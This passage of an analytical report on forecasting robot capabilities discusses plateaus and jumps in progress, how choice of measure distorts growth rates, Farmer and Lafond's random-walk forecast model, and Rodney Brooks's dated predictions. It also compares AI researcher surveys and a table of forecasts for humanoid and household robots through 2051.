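Only four of the nine rows have a growth factor, and three of those are for speed. In all three, speed was not the main limitation at the end of the period.

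### Plateaus, jumps and the sale of one ability

The Cart's row looks like a steady doubling every two years because it has only two points. Cases with more results mostly show long plateaus and sudden jumps. The best distance in DARPA's desert race rose 18-fold between 2004 and 2005, and might have risen further on a longer course. Humanoid running speed less than doubled between 2011 and 2025, then rose 2.5-fold in a year. (Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* confirms the slower of the two reported times for 2025, 21.5 seconds.)

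Jumps like these are common in other technologies. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined 1.74 million records of electronic components. It tracked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached. It counted a rise of more than about 26% over the previous best as an advance. Of the episodes of advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the total gain on average.

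The second figure exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because M'Hamdi and Jeong included only periods that began with a large gain. Purely random changes would also look front-loaded if selected that way. Their attempt to predict the advances is more useful to a forecaster. Adding information about the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve forecasts based on the history of the best products alone. A forecaster who expects jumps may therefore still be unable to tell when the next one will come.

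Counting wins can make steady progress look like a jump, just as counting completed tasks can. On the chess rating scale, a program that starts 800 points behind its opponent and gains 40 points a year should score about 1% at first, 9% after ten years and 50% after 20. An observer who counted only wins would see little progress in the first decade. Table tennis robots may have improved this way before they could win a match, but nobody rated them on a common scale, so there is no way to check.

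Robot vacuums and wire-guided factory vehicles followed a different course, in which sales grew for decades while the machines' range of jobs hardly widened.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

A growth factor is very sensitive to a starting value near zero. E0's speed is uncertain by only about 0.15 km/h. A difference that small would have no practical importance, but it changes the growth factor for the following 25 years threefold. If the starting value is zero, as with table tennis wins, no growth factor exists.

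Growth factors also make early progress look greater than later progress, because the starting values are small. The speed of Honda's robots rose by about 9 km/h between 1986 and 2011, a factor of at least 42. The speed of the fastest humanoid rose by 25 km/h between August 2025 and August 2026, a factor of only 2.5. Growth factors suit a measure if each doubling is about equally hard or useful. This need not be true of walking speed. A robot becomes useful in a building at around 4 km/h, and doubling that speed adds little there.

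Even a change of units can alter the doubling time. At the Beijing games, the best standing high jump by a humanoid rose from 0.95 metres in 2025 to 2.88 metres in 2026, according to Humanoid Guide's *X-Humanoid posts 9.39 second 100 meter run in Beijing*. The height of a jump is roughly proportional to the square of the take-off speed:

height = (take-off speed)² / (2 × gravity)

The height therefore tripled, but the take-off speed rose only about 1.7-fold. The doubling time was about seven and a half months for height and about 15 months for speed, even though both measures describe the same two jumps. This calculation ignores the size of the robot's body. Doubling times differ in the same way for any pair of measures in which one is proportional to the square of the other, such as a car's speed and the energy of its collisions.

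A harder task can make progress look like decline. Stanford's next car after Stanley, Junior, drove through DARPA's mock town in 2007. Stanford Racing Team's *Race Log* gives Junior's average speed as 13.7 mph over 55.96 miles, compared with Stanley's 19.1 mph in the desert. Junior was the more capable car because it could drive among other vehicles. The 13.7 mph average excludes 78 minutes during which the organisers had paused the car, and including them lowers it to 10.4 mph.

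An observer can reduce these problems by choosing the measure before seeing the results and tying it to a use. For a delivery robot, the measure might be parcels delivered per human intervention on a fixed set of streets. Most of the early machines had no such test, so people who compare them with later robots choose the measure already knowing which abilities improved.

### What drove the improvements

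Better computers helped in almost every case, though at different stages. The Cart needed a faster computer while driving. Modern walking robots need little computing power as they walk. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neural networks that control their legs usually have fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than Figure's Helix. Most of the computing happens beforehand, when the network learns from thousands of hours of simulated practice.

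The new runners needed more than computing power. *Learning-based legged locomotion* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) attributes the faster progress to deep learning, better simulation and affordable, high-performance hardware. Frey and colleagues explain what changed in the motors. Older electric motors turned fast but with little force, so each joint needed a large set of gears. The gears added friction and resistance, so a leg could not easily give way when it struck the ground. Newer motors are wide and flat and produce more turning force, so they need much less gearing. The current through the motor also gives a good estimate of the force at the joint, so the robot can control that force without a separate sensor.

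Sensors mattered most where robots had to find their way. Stanley relied on lasers, and small cameras and laser scanners now let legged robots map the ground ahead. For hands, data has been scarce because simulators model cloth badly. This helps explain why legs improved faster than hands once simulation took little compute.

Money and competition concentrated effort on particular tasks, as DARPA's prize did for desert driving and the Beijing games did for running. The number of teams at the games rose by 138% in 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. But if entrants' speeds followed a bell curve, having 2.4 times as many entrants would raise the expected best speed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The larger field therefore can't explain much of the 2.5-fold rise unless the new teams were better funded or more skilled.

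A simpler environment, such as a motorway or a running track, contributed to nearly every success. Frey and colleagues write that legged robots now cross flat ground reliably and manage rough ground increasingly well, but still can't tell what they are stepping on. They can measure the shape of a pile of branches, for example, without detecting that it may collapse.

Of these causes, only computing had a long and fairly regular record that someone could have extended in 1979 or 2000. Simulation, motor design and recordings of people folding towels had no comparable record. Forecasters tended to rely on computing partly because it was the input they could measure.

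### A model of how trends go wrong

The usual way to extend a trend is to draw a straight line through past values on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that after a bad year the technology returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that it carries on from wherever it has got to. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

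Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the technology's cost in year *t*. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in *y*, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock, *n*(*t*), is that year's unpredictable departure from the average. In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of *K*. The same equation can describe performance, and μ is then positive if the technology is improving.

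To make a forecast, someone estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it for *T* years. The variance of the forecast error is then:

variance = K² × (T + T²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each adds *K*² to the variance, so *T* of them add *K*²*T*. The second comes from not knowing the true drift, which is estimated by averaging *m* past changes. That average has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *T* years multiplies the error by *T* and its variance by *T*². Once the forecast covers more years than the data, uncertainty about the drift adds more variance than all the future shocks together.

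Suppose *K* is 0.2. In about two years out of three, the year's growth will then be within a factor of 1.22 of the average. For comparison, Farmer and Lafond's estimates of *K* are 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors and 0.02 for American milk. With ten yearly changes and a 25-year horizon:

variance = 0.04 × (25 + 625/10) = 3.5

The standard deviation is the square root of 3.5, or 1.87. Because *y* is a logarithm, this corresponds to a factor of e^1.87, or about 6.5. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value will differ from the forecast by more than this factor, in either direction. With 25 years of data, the variance falls to 2 and the factor to about 4.1. Even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, future shocks would still leave a factor of 2.7.

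Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. By their fitted line, a *K* of 0.2 is typical of a technology that doubles about every three years, which grows about 370-fold in 25 years. With ten years of data, the one-standard-deviation range around this forecast is about 57-fold to 2,400-fold, so a forecaster can be confident that progress in such a technology will be large but not of how large.

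### How the model did on real costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and solar panels. They estimated the drift for each forecast from just five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

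The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest form. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that shocks partly carry over into the next year:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

In this version, *v*(*t*) is the new shock in year *t*, and θ is the share of the previous year's shock that carries over. The best match came from θ = 0.63. In the example with *K* = 0.2, this value widens the error from a factor of 6.5 to about 12 with ten years of data, and from 4.1 to about 7 with 25 years.

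The figure of 0.63 may compensate for other faults in the model. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. Some of the extra error could come from lasting changes in the rate of progress, which the model does not include. At longer horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this well.

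Later tests give the approach some support. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) checked related forecasts against wind turbine costs. The forecasts were somewhat too high overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The two methods performed about equally well on 51 products and technologies, because production usually grew at a steady rate. Wright's law could be more useful for humanoids if their production suddenly grows much faster, but it would predict only their cost, and cheaper robots are not necessarily more capable.

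### Why robot abilities fit the model less well

Dollars per watt, adjusted for inflation, measure much the same thing from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond call the lack of such constant units a "ubiquitous problem" and mention television sets, which became much better as well as cheaper. The problem is worse for robots, because researchers tend to move on to a harder task once a robot can do an easy one.

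Robot records also contain too few points to show how uncertain a trend is. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from only the first and last values, and they estimate *K* from the years between. The Cart and Stanley provide only two points, which give a drift but no *K*, so the formula can't be used to calculate how wrong an extension of their trend might be.

The report's five humanoid speeds, for 2000, 2005, 2011, 2025 and 2026, give a rough estimate of 0.5 for *K*. Without the 2026 speed, which comes from a single race, the estimate is about 0.3. If *K* is 0.5, extending the trend for another 25 years gives a speed of about 960 km/h, with a one-standard-deviation range of 24 to 38,000 km/h. The bottom of this range is impossible because a record can't fall, and the top is close to the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth.

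The model fails here partly because it has no upper limit. According to *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026), the best speeds of most four-legged robots depend largely on how much power their motors can deliver relative to the robot's weight. Their speed can't keep doubling unless that ratio does too. The number of attempts per failure can in theory rise without limit, but some causes of failure, such as a broken floorboard, may be outside the robot's control.

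Forecasts that name a technology and a date avoid some of these problems. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 such forecasts from the 1990s for about 2020, including one that armies would use robotic ground vehicles as scouts. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each had come true, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about gathering and processing information and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. A robot needs both kinds of technology, so its computing may be ready by the forecast date when its body is not, which is roughly what happened with Moravec's forecasts.

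A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti discuss, found a much lower success rate, only 14% for technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Kott and Perconti asked whether a tested system existed by the target date, even if nobody used it routinely. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. Forecasters seem to be much better at predicting what will exist than when. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, Pomerleau's 1995 prediction of fully autonomous driving within 10 to 20 years failed. Even his latest date, 2015, allows a margin only to 2021, a year before San Francisco had fully driverless taxis.

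### The robots that had no successors

People remember Shakey and the Stanford Cart largely because later robots did more of what those two had begun to do. Someone who estimates the usual rate of progress from famous early robots therefore leaves out most of the failures. This selection bias can create an apparent trend where none exists. If 100 lines of research had a true drift of zero and a *K* of 0.2, chance alone would typically make the luckiest about 12 times as good after 25 years as when it started. A historian who wrote only about that line would find a doubling time of about seven years.

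The cost data have a similar bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of technologies that improve, but they decided which to drop using each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. American nuclear power got two or three times more expensive over the period they show, and for decades expert forecasts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

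Kott and Perconti counted the forecasts that came true, but not the important technologies that nobody had forecast. A list of predictions can therefore score well even if it omits the most important development.

The Cart project nearly ended. Moravec called it "the poor relation" of Stanford's Hand-Eye project, which worked on robot arms and vision, and complained that no senior researcher was committed enough to it. He described the project in the early 1970s as essentially nonexistent, and several students who joined it soon left. An observer at Stanford in 1973 would have had good reason to study the arms and ignore the Cart.

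Several other lines of robot research have stalled or progressed slowly, according to Frey and colleagues:

- **Hydraulic legs:** these powered General Electric's Walking Truck, a machine of the 1960s that a person controlled, and later Raibert's runners and BigDog. They are strong for their weight, but they are also complicated, inefficient, noisy and prone to leaks. Interest has declined since electric motors improved.
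- **Artificial muscles:** these could be softer and smaller than motors and produce more force for their weight. They are still hard to make and control, and they wear out too soon for commercial robots.
- **Touch-sensitive skin:** this would let a robot feel contact anywhere on its body. It is not durable enough for wide use and is difficult to build into a robot.

The best machine of the day can mislead forecasters about which technology will lead later. In 1988, the world's fastest legged robot was hydraulic, and a forecaster extending its record would naturally have expected faster hydraulic machines. The fastest humanoids now use electric motors, which in 1988 were too weak for their weight to look like the better choice.

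A stalled line of research may also recover, as neural networks did after the 1980s. Artificial muscles and robot skin could recover too, but their record so far is no guide to when.

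## Forecasts for robots to 2051

Forecasters who distrust trends can rely on judgement instead, and if they date their predictions, anyone can check them. Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Allen and co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. AI researchers have also given dates in a series of surveys that began in 2016. Both records are now long enough to compare with what robots have done.

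### Brooks's predictions since 2018

Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. A few set a deadline, and he marks the least likely events "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In mid-2026 Brooks declared seven of his predictions settled ahead of their dates. Two were about robots that he had said would not be in use before 2028. One robot would give an elderly person physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. The other would carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. Eight of the ten years he had allowed had passed, and he saw no real progress on either. A carmaker and a humanoid company had filmed a robot delivering a parcel to an easy doorstep in 2019, but he thought robots were still not much closer to making such deliveries for real. He is very likely right, because no company will deploy within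 18 months something that nobody has yet demonstrated properly.

But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who expects parcel robots in 2029 and someone who expects them in 2090 can both say "no earlier than 2028", and both will be right unless the robots arrive sooner. Brooks, for example, now calls his own dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

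Predictions with deadlines are more informative, and Brooks has done worse with them. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and conversational software with long-term memory in use by 2025. He says he was too optimistic about both. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but admits he did not foresee that it would be large language models. His only unresolved robot prediction with a deadline is that dexterous hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040, and he wrote "I hope!" beside the later date.

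Probabilities would make the list easier to judge. One common method scores each forecast like this:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no parcel robot is in use by 2028, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.16, whereas Brooks's method treats the two forecasts alike.

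Brooks is also his own judge. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what companies promised but depend on help that the public doesn't see. This is a fair response to hidden remote operation, but it leaves him to decide what counts. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers already choose where they are going, and many people would say the prediction has failed. Brooks still lists it as open. (He reports that a Waymo taxi recently dropped him off somewhere other than his house, after the app had promised to take him there.)

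He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He judged this prediction more strictly, agreeing to count Waymo's cars although he had meant cars with no human help at all. He expected the company to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and did not believe it could grow fivefold in the following year. It was in 15 by November, so it would have to more than triple to reach 50, and the prediction still looks safe.

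### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Random groups of these researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Three of the tasks needed a robot, and the table gives the date by which the group as a whole thought there was an even chance of success.

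| Task | People asked | Even chance by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 30 | Start of 2022 | Not met, mainly because robots are too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, without specialised hardware | 35 | Autumn 2024 | Probably not met, as robots still can't assemble ordinary furniture |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 28 | Spring 2028 | Probably within reach |

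The 5 km street race that the researchers forecast has not taken place, but Honor's robot Lightning averaged 25 km/h over a half-marathon in April 2026. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, while the best human time on a road is a little under 13. Kerbs and sharp corners might slow the robot on a street. If they didn't, the forecast date was about two years too late.

Two late results and one early one are weak evidence of the researchers' accuracy. They gave only an even chance for each date, so even perfectly judged dates would often produce a result like this. Their mistake about the order is more revealing. They expected the wait for robots that could fold laundry to be about half as long as the wait for robots that could outrun people, but the running came first. They were experts in machine learning, and most of them probably knew little about cloth or motors. Moravec's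 paradox implied that physical skills would be hard, but not which physical skill would be harder.

The survey was repeated with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the expected date had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey. The estimate for folding laundry was less than six years in 2016, and in 2023 researchers still thought there was at least an even chance that AI would be able to do it to the 2016 standard within ten years.

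The later surveys also defined "feasible" loosely, counting any task that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve in less than a year if it chose to. Someone could therefore argue that LEGO assembly is already feasible but nobody has bothered to do it. This makes the forecasts almost impossible to prove wrong before a robot succeeds.

### How the survey dates depend on the question

The surveys also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so it requires robots that can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. A separate group of respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation.

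| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, which had 1,580 eligible respondents.

The two columns have always been more than 50 years apart, though they should be close, since a job is made up of tasks. One column implies that robots will probably be able to do all physical work by 2051, and the other implies that they probably won't. Grace and colleagues don't know why the columns differ so much. The second group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think about practical obstacles that "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

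Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while the other half gave the chance of success within set numbers of years. Both questions measure the same expectation, but answers to the first put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. To combine the two into the published date, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement, so the same answers can produce different dates.

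The respondents' opinions have also changed quickly. In 2016 they thought machines might do every task in 45 years, but in 2024 they thought it might take 18. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after ChatGPT's release. Nothing comparable happened in robotics during those months, which suggests that respondents were applying their experience of software to physical work. The surveys can also miss people who work on the newest systems. According to Portfolio, the organisers think they have too few respondents from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

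### Four time scales

Brooks thinks bad forecasts often come from confusing four different speeds. He writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Improvements may then arrive every six months or so, which makes the whole field seem to be moving at that pace. Hype moves faster still. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, but by the time he wrote the article, almost every AI advertisement on the buses was for them.

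The third speed is deployment. Brooks says that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. He first saw a talk about Dickmanns's self-driving car in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small share of the city's cars. The last and slowest speed is economic change. Brooks says that technologies such as electric power in homes and container shipping reshaped the world economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use.

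If robots gave a solid demonstration of housework in 2026, then at these speeds widespread use would come in the late 2040s at the earliest and an economic transformation 50 years later, in the late 2090s. Brooks would probably count from a later year, because he doesn't think most of today's demonstrations are solid.

When a reader asked Brooks whether such cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it isn't evidence, and he chose the examples. ChatGPT is an exception to his figure of 20 years for software, since it had about 100 million users within a few months of its release. It spread quickly because people already owned the phones and computers needed to use it. Hardly anyone owns a humanoid robot, so ChatGPT is weak evidence that robots will spread as quickly.

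Brooks (2025) gave a similar rule for reliability in a talk to an AI conference, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*. He said that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady work after a laboratory demonstration before it succeeds 99.9% of the time, and that each further ten years adds another nine. By this rule, a robot demonstrated in 2026 would reach 99.9% in 2036 at the earliest and 99.99% in 2046. If it did ten jobs a day, it would fail about once every 100 days at 99.9% and once every 1,000 days at 99.99%.

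A tenfold improvement every ten years means doubling about every three years. This is slower than the gains Stanley's team made in 2005 but similar to the long-run growth in several of the measures since 1979. Brooks gives no data for the rule in his slides, but he has sold robots for more than 30 years, so his rule deserves some weight.

Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones over the decade to 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near during that time, unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. He is more hopeful about specialised machines. Suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles over the past eight years, while hands with fingers have improved very slowly. He expects similar success for machines designed to handle fruit, clothing or small parts.

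He also predicts that the word "humanoid" will come to cover robots with wheels, two-fingered grippers or three arms. This has already started. An article from The Economist in Hindustan Times calls a robot made by the New York company Reflex a humanoid, although it has pincers instead of hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. If the meaning keeps changing, a forecast that humanoids will be common by 2040 could come true because of machines its author would not have called humanoids.

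### Reasons to expect faster progress

Language models can now direct robots without special training. The Economist reports that OpenAI's model Astra, which was not designed for physical work, learned to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. If general models can already plan movements and correct them using video of the result, robot makers will benefit from every improvement in those models without paying to develop it.

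The best reply is that painting needs very little control of force. A brush bends, the paper stays where it is, and a bad stroke does no harm. Astra's picture is also a demonstration, with no published success rate. It supports the claim that robots will soon understand what people want and plan how to do it, but it is almost no evidence that they can control force well enough to hold a wet glass.

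Prices have fallen quickly too. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. One of New York University roboticist Ludovic Righetti's first humanoids cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs around $50,000. Prices fell partly because drone makers created a market for small, strong motors and electric car makers improved batteries. Cheaper robots let more laboratories run experiments and let companies collect data from larger fleets.

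If prices kept halving every 13 months, as Unitree's recently have, a humanoid would cost about a hundredth of a yuan in 2051. At the slower rate implied by Righetti's figures, it would cost about $1,200. Unitree's average price also depends on which robots it sells. In 2024 it introduced a smaller humanoid at a fraction of the price of its full-sized one, and sales of the smaller model lower the average even if the price of the larger one doesn't change. Buyers have not yet found much work for the robots. More than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

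A third reason for optimism is that robots improve when they learn from more data. Figure's model did far better in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on videos of people, and Physical Intelligence found that such videos became useful only once its robot data was large and varied. In language models, errors have tended to fall in a regular way as the data grew:

failure rate = *a* × (amount of data)^(−*b*)

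Here *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. If robots follow the same pattern, companies can buy reliability by collecting data.

The amount of data needed would depend heavily on *b*. Cutting the failure rate of Figure's robot from 44% of attempts to 1% would take about 1,900 times as much data if *b* is 0.5, and about 300,000 times as much if *b* is 0.3. An early experiment might not distinguish the two, because doubling the data would cut failures by 29% in the first case and 19% in the second. The formula also assumes that the data contain what the robot needs to learn. Brooks disputes this, saying that videos leave out touch.

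AI could also speed up robotics by doing the research. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The typical respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. Robotics would benefit from such a speedup along with other fields, through better designs, control software and simulators.

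But a robot's parts take time to test. Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, that test takes 231 days, however quickly an AI system designed the wire. Engineers can shorten the delay by bending the wire faster or testing several designs side by side. Even so, a laboratory that uses AI to design robots ten times as fast will not be able to build and test them ten times as fast.

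### Reasons to expect slower progress

Robot companies themselves cite the shortage of data more often than any other objection. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable store of robot movements exists. William Shi, who runs AgiBot's European business, told The Economist that all robot companies face "a big lack of data".

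Companies reply that they can collect the data. Figure's video library was growing by about 50,000 hours a day in September 2026, and at that rate it would match Goldberg's figure in about 48 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would take 12 years. One Californian robotics executive claims that a fleet of this size would gather training data much faster than YouTube gathers content. This is hard to believe if it refers to hours of video, because the robots would together record at most about 170 hours a minute, and YouTube has put its uploads at more than 500. The claim may be true if it counts several cameras and sensors on each robot.

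Hours of recording are a poor measure of how valuable the data is. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, sends cleaners covered in sensors to people's homes. The first three-hour visit is free, but later ones start at $10 an hour, apparently because the company learns less from a home it has already recorded. A robot fleet that repeats the same chores in the same 10,000 homes would soon produce less valuable data too. Some developers hope to replace part of the data with "world models", which generate an interactive video of a scene for a robot to practise in. Waymo already trains its cars with them. But world models are poor at simulating situations missing from their own training data, so someone still has to record those situations.

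Goldberg proposes starting with conventional engineering. A company would write enough of the software by hand to make a robot useful, then sell the robot and collect data while it works. This is close to how Waymo developed, and the company would not need all the data before its first sale. The approach would favour robots that do one job well.

Reliability is the next difficulty. The Economist's article notes that a working robot may have to repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, often among dust and grease or outdoors. But some jobs tolerate failure. Nobody minds much if a robot leaves a shirt unfolded, just as Roomba owners did not mind a missed patch of floor. The article therefore predicts that robots will begin with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps in homes. This seems right for laundry and tidying, but it doesn't apply to lifting an elderly person out of bed, where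 one fall in 1,000 would be far too many.

Safety also limits what a useful robot can be. A machine strong enough for heavy work can hurt people. Brooks writes that the danger from a walking robot grows with roughly the cube of its weight. Simple mechanics gives a gentler rule, because the energy of a fall is:

energy = mass × gravity × height of fall

A robot of the same shape but 30% taller has about 2.2 times the mass and falls with about 2.9 times the energy, which is why many companies now make small, light humanoids. Brooks objects that these robots can't carry much or support a frail person, and supporting frail people is one of the main jobs companies give as a reason for building humanoids.

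Existing safety rules add to the problem by requiring industrial robots to have a button that cuts power to the motors. A balancing robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had a milder version of this problem with its factory robots, whose arms could drop on a person when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that used current from the unpowered motors as a brake. Brooks thinks an equivalent for walking robots may be possible, but no one has invented it yet. The simplest solution for now is a wheeled base that stays upright without power, although it can't climb stairs.

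One chief executive quoted by Brooks expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Barclays estimated 15,000 humanoids for 2025, so the number would have to almost quadruple every year to reach that level.

The growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which surprised Brooks over the past eight years, suggests what a very fast pace looks like for complex hardware. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year. If the number of humanoids grew at that rate from 15,000 in 2025, it would pass 13 million in about 2046 and reach 65 million in 2051, similar to the number of cleaning robots iRobot has put into homes. Manufacturers could beat this rate if people wanted the product, because robots are much easier to mass-produce than rockets, and car factories have made tens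 of millions of vehicles a year for decades. Demand is less certain because it depends on the robots being useful.

### Does the pace of software AI carry over to robots?

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, compared progress in several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Across nine sets of tests, this length typically doubled about every four months. Tesla's driving software was among the slowest to improve, with a doubling time of well over a year.

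A measure that doubles every 18 months takes 25 years to grow about 100,000-fold, while one that doubles every four months takes less than six. Tesla's software had advantages that household robots lack, such as a fleet of millions of cars to collect data and a body that engineers had perfected long before. If driving still progressed more slowly than coding, a forecaster should hesitate to apply the pace of coding to housework.

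One example can't settle the question, and driving is an unusual one. A coding assistant can fail half the time and still save its user work, but driving software has to avoid rare and dangerous mistakes, and each improvement makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. A robot that tidies toys is more like the coding assistant in this respect.

The results of 2026 suggest that how far progress can be projected depends on the skill. Where engineers can simulate a task accurately, as with running and table tennis, robots went from mediocre to better than most or all people within a year or two. This is as fast as anything in software, since the learning also took place inside a computer. Progress in folding cloth, which simulators model badly, has followed the supply of real recordings. Better language models will help with both kinds of task by interpreting instructions and planning the steps,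 but they help most when the robot can already perform the movements reliably.

Forecasters could therefore follow progress in simulators as closely as progress in robots. If developers learn to simulate cloth, liquids and skin as well as they now simulate a running track, robot hands could improve as abruptly as robot legs did, but nobody has a trend from which to predict when.

### Dated forecasts for 2030 to 2051

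Most of the forecasts in the table fall within the next 25 years. The last row gives the survey's date for every job, which is much later.

| Date | Forecast | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2040 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Brooks, 2018 |
| Not before 2030 | An expensive robot can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Brooks, 2018 |
| By 2033 | At least an even chance that AI can fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023 |
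| Not before 2035 | An affordable robot can get around almost any American home | Brooks, 2018 |
| To 2036 | Robot hands in practical use remain far worse than human ones | Brooks, 2025 |
| 2042 | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Portfolio, survey of December 2024 |
| Not before 2048 | A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Brooks, 2018 |
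| 2098 | Even chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | Portfolio, survey of December 2024 |

Few of these forecasts concern robots alone, and forecasting panels have concentrated on AI in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose typical expert expects AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". The panel's members disagree widely even about software. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Forecasts of robots doing housework, which depends on data and machinery as well as software, should be at least as uncertain.

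The survey date of 2042 is hard to reconcile with Brooks's dates. Machines that could do every human task by 2042 could care for a frail person at home. That work needs more understanding and gentler hands than Brooks expects even from his dog-like robot in 2048. Both forecasts could still be right, because the survey gives only an even chance by 2042 and was about what would be feasible, not what people could buy. But someone planning care homes for 2045 would make very different decisions depending on which forecast they accepted.

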